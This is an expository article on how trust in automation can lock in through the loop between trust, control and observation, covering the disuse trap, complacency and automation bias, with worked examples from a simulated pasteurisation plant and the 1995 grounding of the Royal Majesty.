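# Trust lock-in and the disuse trap when autonomy is shared between people and robots

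## What is an autonomy allocation loop, and what does it mean for trust to lock in?

When a person and a robot share a task, the person's trust often determines how much the robot does alone, so a distrusted robot tends to stay under manual control. But people learn how good a robot is largely by watching it run. This creates an autonomy allocation loop, in which trust determines who is in control, control determines what the person observes, and those observations change trust. The loop can correct a wrong opinion of the robot, but it can also preserve one, in which case trust has locked in. Most of the research comes from human factors, the study of people working with technical systems, and concerns industrial automation. "Robot" here means any machine that can carry out a task on its own, even a pump controller.

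The pump controller belongs to a simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the version that Muir and Moray used in a 1996 experiment. A pump sends raw milk from a vat through a heater, and a valve then sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and is discarded, while cooler milk returns to the first vat to be heated again. The operator's job is to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible. She sets the heater herself, but she can either type in the pump's flow rate or leave it to an automatic controller.

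Suppose she thinks the controller gets 80 batches in 100 right, and that she would get 75 right by hand. (These figures, and those in the later examples about her, are invented.) She leaves the pump on automatic. A fault then makes the controller pump too fast, the milk reaches the valve too cool, and batch after batch goes back to the vat. She sees this on the display, and her estimate of the controller drops to 60. This completes one round of the loop, in which her trust determines her choice of mode, the mode determines what she observes, and she revises her trust based on what she observes. Since 60 is less than 75, she now takes over the pump. Overnight an engineer repairs the controller, which would from then on get 90 batches in 100 right, but nobody tells her. The next day she works the pump by hand and observes only her own performance, so after a second round of the loop her estimate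 of the controller is still 60.

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See described the same cycle in general terms. Operators who do not trust a system are unlikely to use it, so they may learn little about what it can do, and their trust is then unlikely to grow. Operators who trust a system highly may check it less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

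### Trust, reliance and self-confidence

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the agent act. Not everyone separates the two. A much-cited definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention, and some writers equate trust with the vulnerable state. Lee and See follow an older scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They separate trust from reliance because an operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

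Separating trust from reliance matters for lock-in because an operator may leave a controller idle for reasons other than distrust. If reliance were the measure of trust, an idle controller would be distrusted by definition. The worked examples define trust more narrowly than Lee and See do, as the operator's estimate of the controller's success rate. This makes the arithmetic possible but leaves out feeling, which Lee and See regard as central to how trust affects behaviour.

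Self-confidence is the matching estimate of how well the person would do by hand. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, treat it as a state that changes from moment to moment, unlike self-efficacy, a lasting personality trait. The usual rule of thumb is that people engage automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. Gao and Lee's model of an operator running a simulated juice pasteuriser makes the rule exact. The operator's preference for automatic control is

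P = T − SC,

where T is trust and SC is self-confidence. She changes to automatic control when P rises above a threshold θ and back to manual when it falls below −θ. In between, she keeps whichever mode she is already in. A small improvement in trust may therefore change nothing she does.

The rule is also probabilistic, with no sharp cut-off at P = 0. The curve that Gao and Lee fitted to their simulated operators gives about a 61 per cent chance of automatic control when trust and self-confidence are equal. They attribute the excess over 50 per cent to the model's bias towards automatic control, so it is not evidence that people in general favour automatic control.

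The choice depends on the difference between trust and self-confidence, so two people who trust a machine equally can rely on it to different degrees. Lee and See review a study in which a vehicle navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

### Misuse, disuse and calibration

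The standard terms for misplaced reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and they name false alarms as a common cause. They also define abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who work with it. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, which put the benefits of the equipment at risk.

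Misuse and disuse describe behaviour, while calibration, in Lee and See's usage, describes the attitude behind it, specifically how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Lee and See use "temporal specificity" to describe how closely trust follows changes in the machine's capability. The dairy operator's estimate of 60 may have been about right on the day of the fault, but it became wrong overnight because the controller changed and she kept the same estimate.

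Poor calibration does not always produce the wrong choice. If her estimate had fallen only to 78, it would still have been well below the repaired controller's 90 but above her self-confidence of 75, so she would have left the pump on automatic and kept collecting evidence. An error in trust matters for the loop only when it is large enough to put the wrong party in control.

### When the robot picks the mode

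So far the operator has decided when to switch control, but in other designs the robot decides. For example, a controller might estimate the operator's trust from how often she overrides it, and take over the pump only when the estimate is high enough. Although this controller waits until she seems ready, it can still produce the same lock-in, because its estimate now determines who runs the pump, as her choice did before.

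When the controller's estimate of the operator's trust is low, the pump stays in manual mode. The operator doesn't see the controller work, so she has no new reason to trust it. The controller can't learn about her trust either, because it infers trust from overrides, and in manual mode there is nothing to override. If a colleague then persuades her that the repair worked, her trust rises but the estimate may not, which would keep the pump in manual mode against her wishes. Her trust in the controller and the controller's estimate of that trust can each get stuck.

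When the loop locks in at a high level of autonomy, the controller runs the pump, and the operator watches less and overrides the controller less often. Software that treats few overrides as a sign of trust will keep the controller running. But the operator may not have intervened because she wasn't watching closely enough to notice problems.

This argument rests on the structure of the loop, so its strength depends on the design. It applies to a robot that matches its autonomy to estimated trust without accounting for what the operator would learn from seeing it work. Partial autonomy also complicates the argument. Lee and See concede that reliance is often a matter of degree, and a robot that proposes a flow rate for the operator to approve gives her some evidence of its competence while she keeps control.

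### Two forms of lock-in

Trust is locked in when the loop stays in one state even though the robot's real competence would justify the other. In the low-trust form, called the disuse trap, a competent robot stays unused and so cannot regain trust. In the high-trust form, an inadequate robot stays in control because its failures go unnoticed.

One question serves as a test for both: would the person choose differently if they knew the robot's true success rate? For the disuse trap, ask whether the operator would switch the controller on. She puts it at 60 and herself at 75, and the truth is 90, so she would. In general the trap requires

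trust < self-confidence < true success rate.

For high-trust lock-in, ask whether she would take over. Suppose the controller really gets 60 batches in 100 right while she believes the figure is 90. Knowing the truth, she would run the pump herself. Here the order is reversed:

true success rate < self-confidence < trust.

The test identifies a wrong choice, but lock-in also requires that the choice sustain the belief that led to it. In the disuse trap, the person stops using the robot and so stops seeing evidence that could correct the belief. In the high-trust form, the evidence is available, but the person's detection rate, the share of the robot's failures that they notice, is too low to correct it. For example, if the operator is busy with the heater and notices one failure in four, a controller that spoils 40 batches in 100 will seem to her to spoil 10.

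Misplaced self-confidence can spoil a test of whether the robot should be in control. An operator who gets 65 batches in 100 right by hand but believes she gets 95 right will keep the pump in manual even after learning that the controller gets 90 right. She does so because she overrates herself, not because she distrusts the controller. Lee and See cite an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. The test therefore has to give the person both true success rates, the robot's and their own.

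It also matters that, in the question, she knows the rate. Being told the rate is weaker, but it can still have an effect. Lee and See also report work by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, and gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the delay. What people hear from others can therefore change their reliance on a machine without any new observation of it, even when what they hear is inaccurate.

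### Cases that resemble lock-in

An observer who sees only that the operator keeps the pump in manual mode cannot tell a disuse trap from several other conditions. The simplest is justified distrust. If the engineer never came and the controller still gets 60 batches in 100 right, manual control is the correct choice however long she keeps using it, and learning the true rate would not change her mind. Two controllers with the same success rate can also differ in how much harm their failures do. One that fails by pumping too slowly burns the milk, which is then lost, whereas one that fails by pumping too fast only sends the milk round again. An operator may reasonably refuse the first and accept the second.

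Slow recovery is harder to distinguish from the trap, because the two can look identical at any one moment. Trust has inertia, and Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can describe how it changes. A fault has its largest effect immediately and a smaller, fading effect afterwards. In the same research, the time-series model accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in operators' reliance. Jieun Lee likewise concludes from her experiments that trust lost to a fault can recover when error-free operation follows.

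Suppose the dairy operator's estimate is back at 60 and a supervisor tells her to leave the repaired controller on. If each shift closes a fifth of the gap between her estimate and the 90 she observes, her trust passes 75 during the fourth shift, and from then on she would choose automatic control without being told. If she stays in manual mode instead, her estimate remains at 60 however many shifts pass, because she gets no new evidence about the controller. An investigator therefore has to follow her trust over time and check what evidence she has had the chance to see.

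Finally, some people would rather do the work themselves. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, separate three errors that lead people to use automation too much or too little. In an appraisal error, the operator misjudges how useful the automatic or the manual option is. In an action error, she knowingly picks the option with the lower expected outcome. In a recognition error, she does not realise that she has both options. Lock-in, in either form, is an appraisal error that the loop fails to correct. An operator who already knows the true success rate but runs the pump herself because she enjoys it, accepting a few spoiled batches, is making an action error by Beck and colleagues' definition. An operator who has never noticed the automatic setting is making a recognition error, and someone has to point the setting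 out to her before anyone can ask whether she trusts it.

Preference is sometimes hard to tell apart from distrust. Lee and See quote a boiler operator from Zuboff's field studies of computerised plants who used to judge the fire by its colour and the boiler by its sound, and felt uncomfortable away from those sights and smells. His discomfort might have been attachment to a way of working, or it might equally have been doubt about a machine whose condition he could no longer check with his own senses. If it was doubt, good evidence of the machine's performance could have changed his mind.

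## Why does low trust keep itself in place?

An operator in the disuse trap keeps her low opinion of the controller because she learns nothing about it while working by hand. Gao and Lee built this effect into the model that gives the rule P = T − SC. They started from decision field theory, a psychological account of how a preference between two options builds up over time until it is strong enough to produce a choice. The original theory covers single decisions, and they extended it to a series in which each choice affects what the person learns before the next one.

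### From belief to trust to choice

The model separates belief from trust. Belief, B, is the operator's running estimate of the controller's capability, and C is its true capability. When she has evidence about the controller, her belief moves part of the way towards the truth at each step n:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₁) × [C(n−1) − B(n−1)].

The number b₁ is 1 or more and describes how well the display conveys the controller's performance. At b₁ = 1 she closes the whole gap in one step, and at b₁ = 10 she closes a tenth of it. When she has no evidence, her belief drifts back towards its initial value, B(0):

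B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₀) × [B(0) − B(n−1)].

Here b₀, also 1 or more, sets how quickly the operator's belief returns to her first opinion. At b₀ = 1 it returns at once, while a very large b₀ leaves it almost exactly where the last evidence put it. The true capability C does not appear in this equation, so her belief would follow the same path whether an engineer repaired the controller or wrecked it.

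Trust follows belief with a lag:

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n−1) + s × B(n) + ε(n).

The number s lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that trust has a lot of inertia. The term ε is random variation from influences such as wandering attention. Self-confidence, SC, follows an equation of the same form, with the operator's belief about her own manual performance in place of her belief about the controller. Her preference is again T − SC, and she changes mode at the same thresholds, θ and −θ.

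The dairy operator's case shows how the equations work together. Her belief and her trust both start at 80 batches in 100, and her self-confidence stays at 75. The example uses b₁ = 2, s = 0.5 and θ = 10 points, and omits the random term. The fault cuts the controller's true rate to 40. After one update, her belief is 60 and her trust is 70, so her preference is −5 and she stays on automatic. After the second, her belief is 50 and her trust is 60, so her preference is −15 and she takes over the pump. The engineer then repairs the controller, which raises its true rate to 90. What happens next depends on whether she can see the controller's performance while she works by hand. The last column below is for the case where she cannot, with b₀ = 50.

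| Updates after the repair | Trust if she can see the controller's performance | Trust if she cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 65.0 | 55.3 |
| 2 | 72.5 | 53.2 |
| 3 | 78.8 | 52.5 |
| 4 | 83.1 | 52.4 |
| 5 | 85.9 | 52.6 |

If she can see that the controller now works, her trust passes 85 at the fifth update, which puts her preference above 10, and she returns to automatic control. If she cannot see this, her trust keeps falling at first because it is still adjusting to the low belief the fault caused. It then rises very slowly towards her initial opinion of 80, which is below the 85 she needs, so she never returns to automatic control.

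With no threshold, she would return after about 90 updates, when her trust passed 75. She would return because her old opinion had come back, and she would do the same if nobody had repaired the controller. If her initial opinion had been 70, she would never return. An operator's first impression of a machine can therefore matter long afterwards if she stops using it, though the loop needs further conditions to have two stable states.

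Operators can also use the controller and still have too low an opinion of it. In Gao and Lee's simulations, operators could barely sense a gradual change in capability once b₁ reached 100. A researcher's blog post, *most people dont trust automation and it gets worse*, reports a similar result from an experiment in which users did not regain trust as the automation improved. The researcher attributes this partly to the lack of performance feedback, since users who were not judging the automation's performance for themselves could not tell that it was improving.

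### Evidence that depends on who is in control

The two columns of trust differ because of what Gao and Lee call the type of automation. Automation is mode-independent if people can observe its capability whether or not they are relying on it. In their example, an air traffic controller who ignores the information on the radar screen can still see how well the radar is working. Automation is mode-dependent if people can observe its capability only while they are using it. An example is the automatic sorter on a photocopier, because someone who sorts the pages by hand doesn't learn whether it would have sorted them correctly.

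Whether people can judge automation they aren't relying on depends roughly on what it does. Automation that gathers information usually produces something to look at even when nobody acts on it, but automation that carries out an action leaves nothing to see when a person does the job instead. Most robots act, so people can usually see their competence only while the robots are in control, unless a designer adds another way to show it. For example, a pump controller could display the flow rate it would have chosen.

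An operator's evidence about her own skill can also depend on the mode. She gets no fresh evidence while the pump is on automatic, but starts to get some when she takes over. In the experimental data that Gao and Lee used, self-confidence rose markedly when people took manual control during automation faults (the curve they show is an average over six people). This could deepen the disuse trap. While the operator works by hand, she has no reason to think better of the controller, but she may well become more confident in herself. If she does, she will need a higher opinion of the controller than before to switch back to it.

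Gao and Lee tested how much the type of automation matters by simulating a controller that outperforms manual control, develops faults that make it worse, and then recovers, while manual capability stays constant. They ran the simulation once with mode-independent automation and once with mode-dependent automation. Reliance was the same in both until the faults ended. Operators in both versions then tended to stay in manual mode because trust and reliance have inertia. Those with mode-independent automation could see that the controller had recovered and went back to it, while those with mode-dependent automation could not see this and were more likely to stay in manual mode.

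Gao and Lee suggest that this may help explain a conflict between earlier experiments. Lee and Moray found in 1992 that trust did not recover fully when a pump controller became more reliable, but Riley, and separately Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, found that people went back to automation without delay once it recovered. A pump controller is hard to judge from manual mode, which fits the explanation. But the experiments also used different tasks, and the type of automation is only one possible cause of the conflict.

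### How well the data support the model

The data came from an experiment by See in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice pasteuriser. Some heard continuous sound that tracked the state of the plant, and the rest heard unrelated noise. Half met faults in automatic control first and in manual control later, and the other half met them in the reverse order. Combining the two types of sound with the two orders gave four conditions. Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 four-minute trials and compared their pattern of reliance with that of the real participants. The model accounted for 74, 77, 77 and 79 per cent of the variance in the four conditions.

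The fit is good, but it is weaker evidence for the model than it appears, because Gao and Lee chose the parameter values partly by searching for ones that fitted these same data. They also say that the model needs checking against a wider range of tasks. The data do support the threshold, because participants tended to spend a whole trial in one mode and the model reproduced this only with a moderate threshold. In the condition where the fit was 79 per cent, setting θ to zero reduced it to 6 per cent, because the simulated operators kept switching back and forth.

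A larger problem is that this experiment never created the conditions for the disuse trap. Gao and Lee treated its automation as mode-independent. Every trial began in automatic control, and the controller's capability stayed the same throughout a trial, so even a participant who always switched to manual had a chance to see how the controller performed. The result for mode-dependent automation comes from a simulation, so it shows what follows from the model's assumptions but not that people behave that way.

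The same problem affects the drift back to an initial opinion. Because participants could always judge the automation, the no-evidence equation never applied to their belief about it. It applied only to their belief about their own manual skill while the automation was running. Even there, a medium value of b₀ improved the fit by only 5 per cent in one condition and not at all in the other three. These data cannot show whether a person's opinion of an unused robot drifts back, stays the same or gets worse.

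A driving experiment shows that mode-dependent automation does not always lead to lock-in. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, studied conditional driving automation, in which the car drives itself and the driver may do something else but must take over when necessary. Such automation is largely mode-dependent because a driver who takes the wheel cannot see how the car would have steered. Twenty drivers each spent about 15 minutes in a simulator. The automation failed twice early in the drive, and each time the car swerved strongly into the next lane for around 20 seconds. Drivers could switch the automation off whenever they liked. Their average trust fell at once, began to rise again within ten seconds of the end of the second failure, and eventually recovered fully.

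The result is compatible with the model if most drivers kept the automation on, or soon went back to it, and so saw it working again. They had a reason to use it, because they could watch videos while it was on. However, Ebinger and colleagues report average trust, which can recover even if one or two drivers never regain confidence. The experiment does show that a visible failure of mode-dependent automation is not enough by itself to trap people in general, and that they also have to stop using it for long enough to miss the automation working again.

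Even someone who has stopped using a robot may start again without new evidence about it. In the model, random variation in trust or self-confidence can push preference over the threshold, and the operator then tries the controller and sees how it performs. Preference also rises if self-confidence falls. *Understanding Is Key*, an analysis of trust in a real-world automation system, refers to pasteurisation experiments in which participants turned to automatic control when faults left them unable to manage by hand, even though it was not very reliable. With her trust at about 53 and her threshold at 10 points, the dairy operator would do the same only if her own work went badly enough to bring her self-confidence below 43, and she would then find out that the controller works.

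### How bad luck can end a good robot's use

The dairy operator lost confidence because of a real fault. A robot that has been equally good all along can also lose its place through an unlucky run of results. Suppose a robot succeeds on 90 per cent of trials and a new operator starts with trust of 0.7. She would succeed on 60 per cent by hand, and if her trust falls below 0.6 she goes manual for good. After each trial her trust becomes

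T′ = 0.7T + 0.3x,

where x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This merges belief and trust into one number and assumes that the number stays put when she has no evidence. The rule resembles one by Jonker and Treur that Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, describe, in which trust changes in proportion to the gap between a person's experience and their current trust.

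A failure is most likely to end the robot's use in the early trials. If the robot fails on the first trial, trust drops to 0.49 and she stops using it. If it succeeds once and then fails, trust rises to 0.79 and falls to 0.553, and she also stops. Two successes raise trust to 0.853, but a failure on the third trial lowers it to 0.597, which is still just too low. After three successes, trust is 0.897, and a failure lowers it only to 0.628, so she keeps using the robot. The robot therefore has to succeed on all of its first three trials, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729. The other 27.1% of such operators would stop using it within three trials, even though it is far better than they are.

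Getting past the third trial does not make the robot safe. Trust never quite reaches 1, so one failure always leaves it below 0.7 and another straight afterwards leaves it below 0.49. Two failures in a row therefore always end the robot's use. When failures have a probability of 0.1, the average wait for two in a row is

(1 + 0.1) / 0.1² = 110 trials,

so she drops the robot after at most 110 trials on average.

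In fact the average is much lower, because the failures need not be adjacent. She keeps using the robot after a failure only if her trust was at least 0.857 beforehand, and after each such failure it takes three successes in a row to return to that level. So she stops using the robot when a failure comes before three successes have accumulated since the previous failure, or since the start. The chance that a given failure comes too soon is again 0.271, so on average it takes 1/0.271, or about 3.7, failures to make her stop. At one failure in every ten trials, that is about 37 trials. A robot that succeeds 99 per cent of the time would last about 3,400 trials on average, but she would eventually stop using that one too.

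She is certain to abandon the robot eventually, because the last two trials always make up 51 per cent of her trust, however long the robot's record. Sooner or later two failures fall close together, and she then stops watching, so nothing can correct the impression they leave. This is an instance of what learning researchers call the hot stove effect.

An operator might instead average all past trials, roughly as in Guo and Yang's model, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also describe. The model keeps two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones, and predicts trust as α/(α + β). Suppose each trial adds 1 to the appropriate total and the operator starts with α = 7 and β = 3. Her trust is again 0.7, as if she had already watched ten trials. Two failures at the start would still bring it below 0.6, to 7/12. But each new result carries less weight in the average than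 the one before, and over time the average approaches the true rate of 0.9.

The probability that she ever stops using the robot is about 1.4 per cent. If her initial opinion counts for only one trial (α = 0.7 and β = 0.3), the probability is about 20 per cent, nearly all of it from a failure on one of the first two trials. Lock-in is therefore possible for this operator but not certain, and if she is still using the robot after its early trials, she will probably keep using it.

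Real people seem to resemble both operators in some ways. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) lists stabilisation as a property of trust, meaning that an average person's trust settles down over repeated interactions with the same automation. This fits averaging better than fixed weights, under which trust keeps jumping by the same amounts indefinitely. But the paper also reports that failures affect trust much more strongly than successes do, which makes things worse for the robot under either rule.

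Suppose that, with fixed weights, a failure still removes 30 per cent of trust but a success closes only 10 per cent of the gap between trust and 1. The robot then needs eight successes before the operator will keep using it after a failure, and the probability that she stops using it within eight trials rises from 33 to 57 per cent. The averaging operator can tolerate much of this imbalance. But if each failure adds more than six times as much to β as each success adds to α, her trust in a robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time converges to a value below 0.6, and she too is certain to stop using it.

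## Why does high trust keep itself in place?

An operator who leaves the controller on can see every spoiled batch on her display, so trust that is too high should correct itself if she notices enough of the failures.

### How many failures a person has to notice

Suppose a robot succeeds on a share p of trials and the person would succeed on a share m by hand. The robot is the worse of the two, so p is less than m. The person notices a share d of the robot's failures and takes every other trial for a success. The robot fails on 1 − p of all trials, so the failures she notices make up (1 − p)d of all trials, and the robot's perceived success rate is

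1 − (1 − p)d.

She leaves the robot on as long as this is higher than m, which means as long as

d < (1 − m) / (1 − p).

The right-hand side, her failure rate divided by the robot's, is the break-even detection rate. With p = 0.5 and m = 0.6, it is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. In 100 trials the robot fails 50 times and she would fail 40 times, so she has to notice 40 of the robot's 50 failures before it seems no better than she is. Even if she notices 35 of them, she credits the robot with 65 successes, compared with her own 60, and leaves it on.

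A worse robot is easier to catch, but she must still notice many of its failures. If it succeeds on 20 per cent of trials, the break-even rate is 50 per cent. A robot that always fails would stay on if she noticed fewer than 40 per cent of its failures. A robot only slightly worse than she is, at 58 per cent, would stay on unless she noticed at least 95 per cent of its failures, though keeping it would lower her success rate by little.

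The break-even rate is much lower when people do the job very well by hand. For m = 0.99 and p = 0.9 it is 0.1, so noticing one failure in ten is enough. But this robot fails only ten times in 100 trials, so at that rate she would notice about one failure every 100 trials and might wait a long time before she had noticed enough failures to change her mind.

The formula assumes that she judges her own work correctly and changes mode as soon as the robot looks worse than she is. If she notices only 90 per cent of her own failures, she rates herself at 0.64 instead of 0.6, which makes her readier to take over and lowers the break-even rate from 0.8 to 0.72. A threshold for changing mode, like the one in Gao and Lee's model, makes her less ready to take over. If she rates herself correctly at 0.6 and the threshold is 10 points, she takes over only when she rates the robot below 0.5. The robot's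 true rate is 0.5, so she would leave it on even if she noticed all its failures.

The detection rate is also unlikely to stay fixed. Suppose the robot's true success rate stays at 50 per cent, and she notices 70 per cent of the failures at first, so that it seems to succeed on 65 per cent of trials. This reassures her, so she watches less and notices only half of the failures, which raises the apparent success rate to 75 per cent. If her detection rate then falls to 30 per cent, the apparent success rate rises to 85 per cent.

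### Where the attention goes

Researchers call one form of this inattention complacency, in which a person monitors an automated process too little and so misses its failures or notices them late. Automation bias is the corresponding problem of giving automated advice too much weight or following it without checking. It leads to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system did not alert them, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong recommendation.

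Earlier work had mostly treated complacency as a problem of monitoring and automation bias as a problem of decision-making. In their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that both depend heavily on attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, because she gives less to a task that seems to be running well on its own and more to the tasks she must do herself.

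Their model also contains a feedback loop in which neglecting a reliable system becomes more likely each time nothing bad happens, and less likely after a failure with visible consequences. This helps explain why, as the review concludes, simple practice does not remove complacency, and both experts and novices show it. Practice with automation that works gives people more experience of not checking and seeing no harm result.

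The main early study is Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). In two experiments, 40 people worked at a flight simulation on a personal computer in 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5 or 56.25 per cent. For others, the share alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

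After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. High reliability alone cannot explain this, since the constant conditions included automation that missed nearly half of all malfunctions. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not reliability varied. People could evidently see the failures but missed them when they had other work to do.

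The experiment measured how well people detected failures and did not have them choose who should be in control. It therefore supports one link in the loop: people miss failures when the automation is steady and other work competes for their attention. It does not show whether missing those failures keeps an inadequate machine in use.

### Looking without seeing

Checking a machine less often is only one way to miss its errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) studied people supervising a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis. The supervisor could verify it by clicking to open each relevant reading, usually two to four in total. Supervisors also had other duties, such as recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

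Manzey and colleagues review earlier studies with this kind of task, in which between 21 and 75 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who accepted it had not checked it fully. The tendency was stronger among people who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training. A minority of the participants who had opened all the necessary readings also made the error, even though they had the contradicting evidence on the screen.

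The 2012 experiments suggest three ways people make such an error. They may not open all the readings they need. They may open them, see the contradiction and decide to believe the aid anyway. Or they may look at the contradicting reading without taking it in, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". A log of which readings the operator opened would reveal only the first of these, because in the other two cases the operator would appear to have checked properly.

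In their second experiment, as in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, failures affected trust more than successes did. High trust may therefore be easier to lower than low trust is to raise, as long as the person notices the failure.

If trust also determines how much a robot does alone, it matters whether people check more autonomous machines less, and the evidence on this is mixed. In one study that Manzey and colleagues review, pilots dealing with icing did worse with an inaccurate aid than with no aid, and the harm was greater if the aid recommended an action as well as identifying the problem. Another study found that people spent more time checking an aid that would act by itself unless they vetoed it, although differences in time pressure make that result hard to interpret. In their own first experiment, with 56 engineering students, Manzey and colleagues found complacency and automation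 bias at every level of automation. Neither depended on how much the aid did, although the researchers had expected more automation bias with more highly automated aids.

### When checking less is sensible

Moray and Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a failure does not prove someone was watching too little. A person monitoring several things should look less often at the ones that rarely fail, so she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention as well as possible. To show that she was complacent, a researcher needs a standard for how often she should have looked, which a poor detection rate does not provide.

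Suppose the dairy operator takes one minute to check a batch and loses 20 minutes later if she misses a bad one. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of a bad batch is above one in 20. If she believes that the controller gets 98 batches in 100 right, she should leave most batches unchecked. But if the controller has since deteriorated to 50 in 100, she will still leave most batches unchecked when she should be checking them, because she is relying on an old success rate and not collecting the evidence that would update it. An occasional check is worth more than the bad batch it might catch, since it also tests whether her estimate still holds.

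Checking rarely does not have to mislead her either. If she inspects 20 of 100 batches at random, finds ten of those 20 spoiled and bases her estimate only on the batches she inspected, she gets the right answer of 50 per cent. Her estimate is less precise than a full check would give, but it is not biased in the controller's favour. The bias in the break-even formula comes from counting unchecked trials as successes. An operator is liable to do this whenever she takes the absence of an alarm or a complaint as a sign that all is well.

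The life-support studies partly meet Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard, because the task determines which readings a person needs to verify a diagnosis. But they do not show that verifying every diagnosis was worth the effort. After a wrong repair order, the participant had to control the system by hand until the right repair was complete. That is a nuisance, but it might be less trouble than checking an aid that was nearly always right. It is easier to judge a case where checking took little effort and the possible loss was very large.

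### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next evening it ran aground on a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The official account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the United States National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

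About an hour after departure, a loose antenna cable cut off the satellite signal to the ship's GPS receiver, which switched to dead reckoning. Dead reckoning estimates position from speed and heading and does not allow for wind or current. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates as if they were satellite positions, while wind and sea pushed the ship steadily west-southwest. This lasted about 33 hours, longer than the 24 hours Lee and See give in their review.

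The crew had many chances to notice. The GPS screen displayed SOL and DR, meaning it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. The officers knew what the letters meant and read coordinates off that screen every hour to plot the ship's position, but all of them testified that they had not seen the letters. The ship also carried Loran-C, a separate system that fixes a position from radio stations on land. The Loran-C gave the correct position after the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned during the voyage.

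More evidence came as the ship approached land. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Sun glare kept him from identifying it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. Lookouts on the next watch reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on Nantucket, normally too far away to be seen from the traffic lanes. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them. He never saw the next buoy in the lanes but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that the radar might have failed to pick up the buoy. Minutes before the grounding, a lookout reported blue and white water ahead.

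All three routes that Manzey and colleagues describe seem to be present here. The officers read the coordinates without taking in the letters beside them. They did not properly use Loran-C to check the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them. When a buoy was missing, the second officer doubted the radar before he doubted the GPS.

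The officers' experience helps to explain why they did not look harder. The GPS had been reliable for more than three years. When it had given bad positions, the map on the radar display usually jumped about and an alarm sounded. The alarm went off if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own dead reckoning by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS was also using dead reckoning, both calculations took their speed and heading from the same instruments, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent. The hourly plotting was no better a check, because the officers took the positions from the GPS and compared them with a map that used the same data.

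The officers may well have believed that they noticed nearly all GPS failures, and they would have been right about the kind that set off the alarm. But people cannot work out from experience what share of failures they notice, because they do not know about the ones they missed. Catching the failures that set off the alarm made the officers confident in the GPS, but it gave them no information about how likely they were to notice a silent one.

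The officers could have compared positions with little extra effort, so saving attention is a weak defence for not doing so. The Loran-C receiver was in the chart room, where they already went to plot each fix. A depth alarm would have taken even less effort, but it was still at its harbour setting of zero. The NTSB estimated that the usual setting of three metres might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

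Competing tasks explain the accident less well. The weather was good and the ship was following a programmed track, so the officers do not seem to have been overloaded. The autopilot's manual contained a warning about a different problem, that a navigator overseeing a faultless system might lose interest in it. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored efficiently when they had nothing else to do, but their sessions lasted half an hour, and the officers had been standing watches with this equipment for weeks or years.

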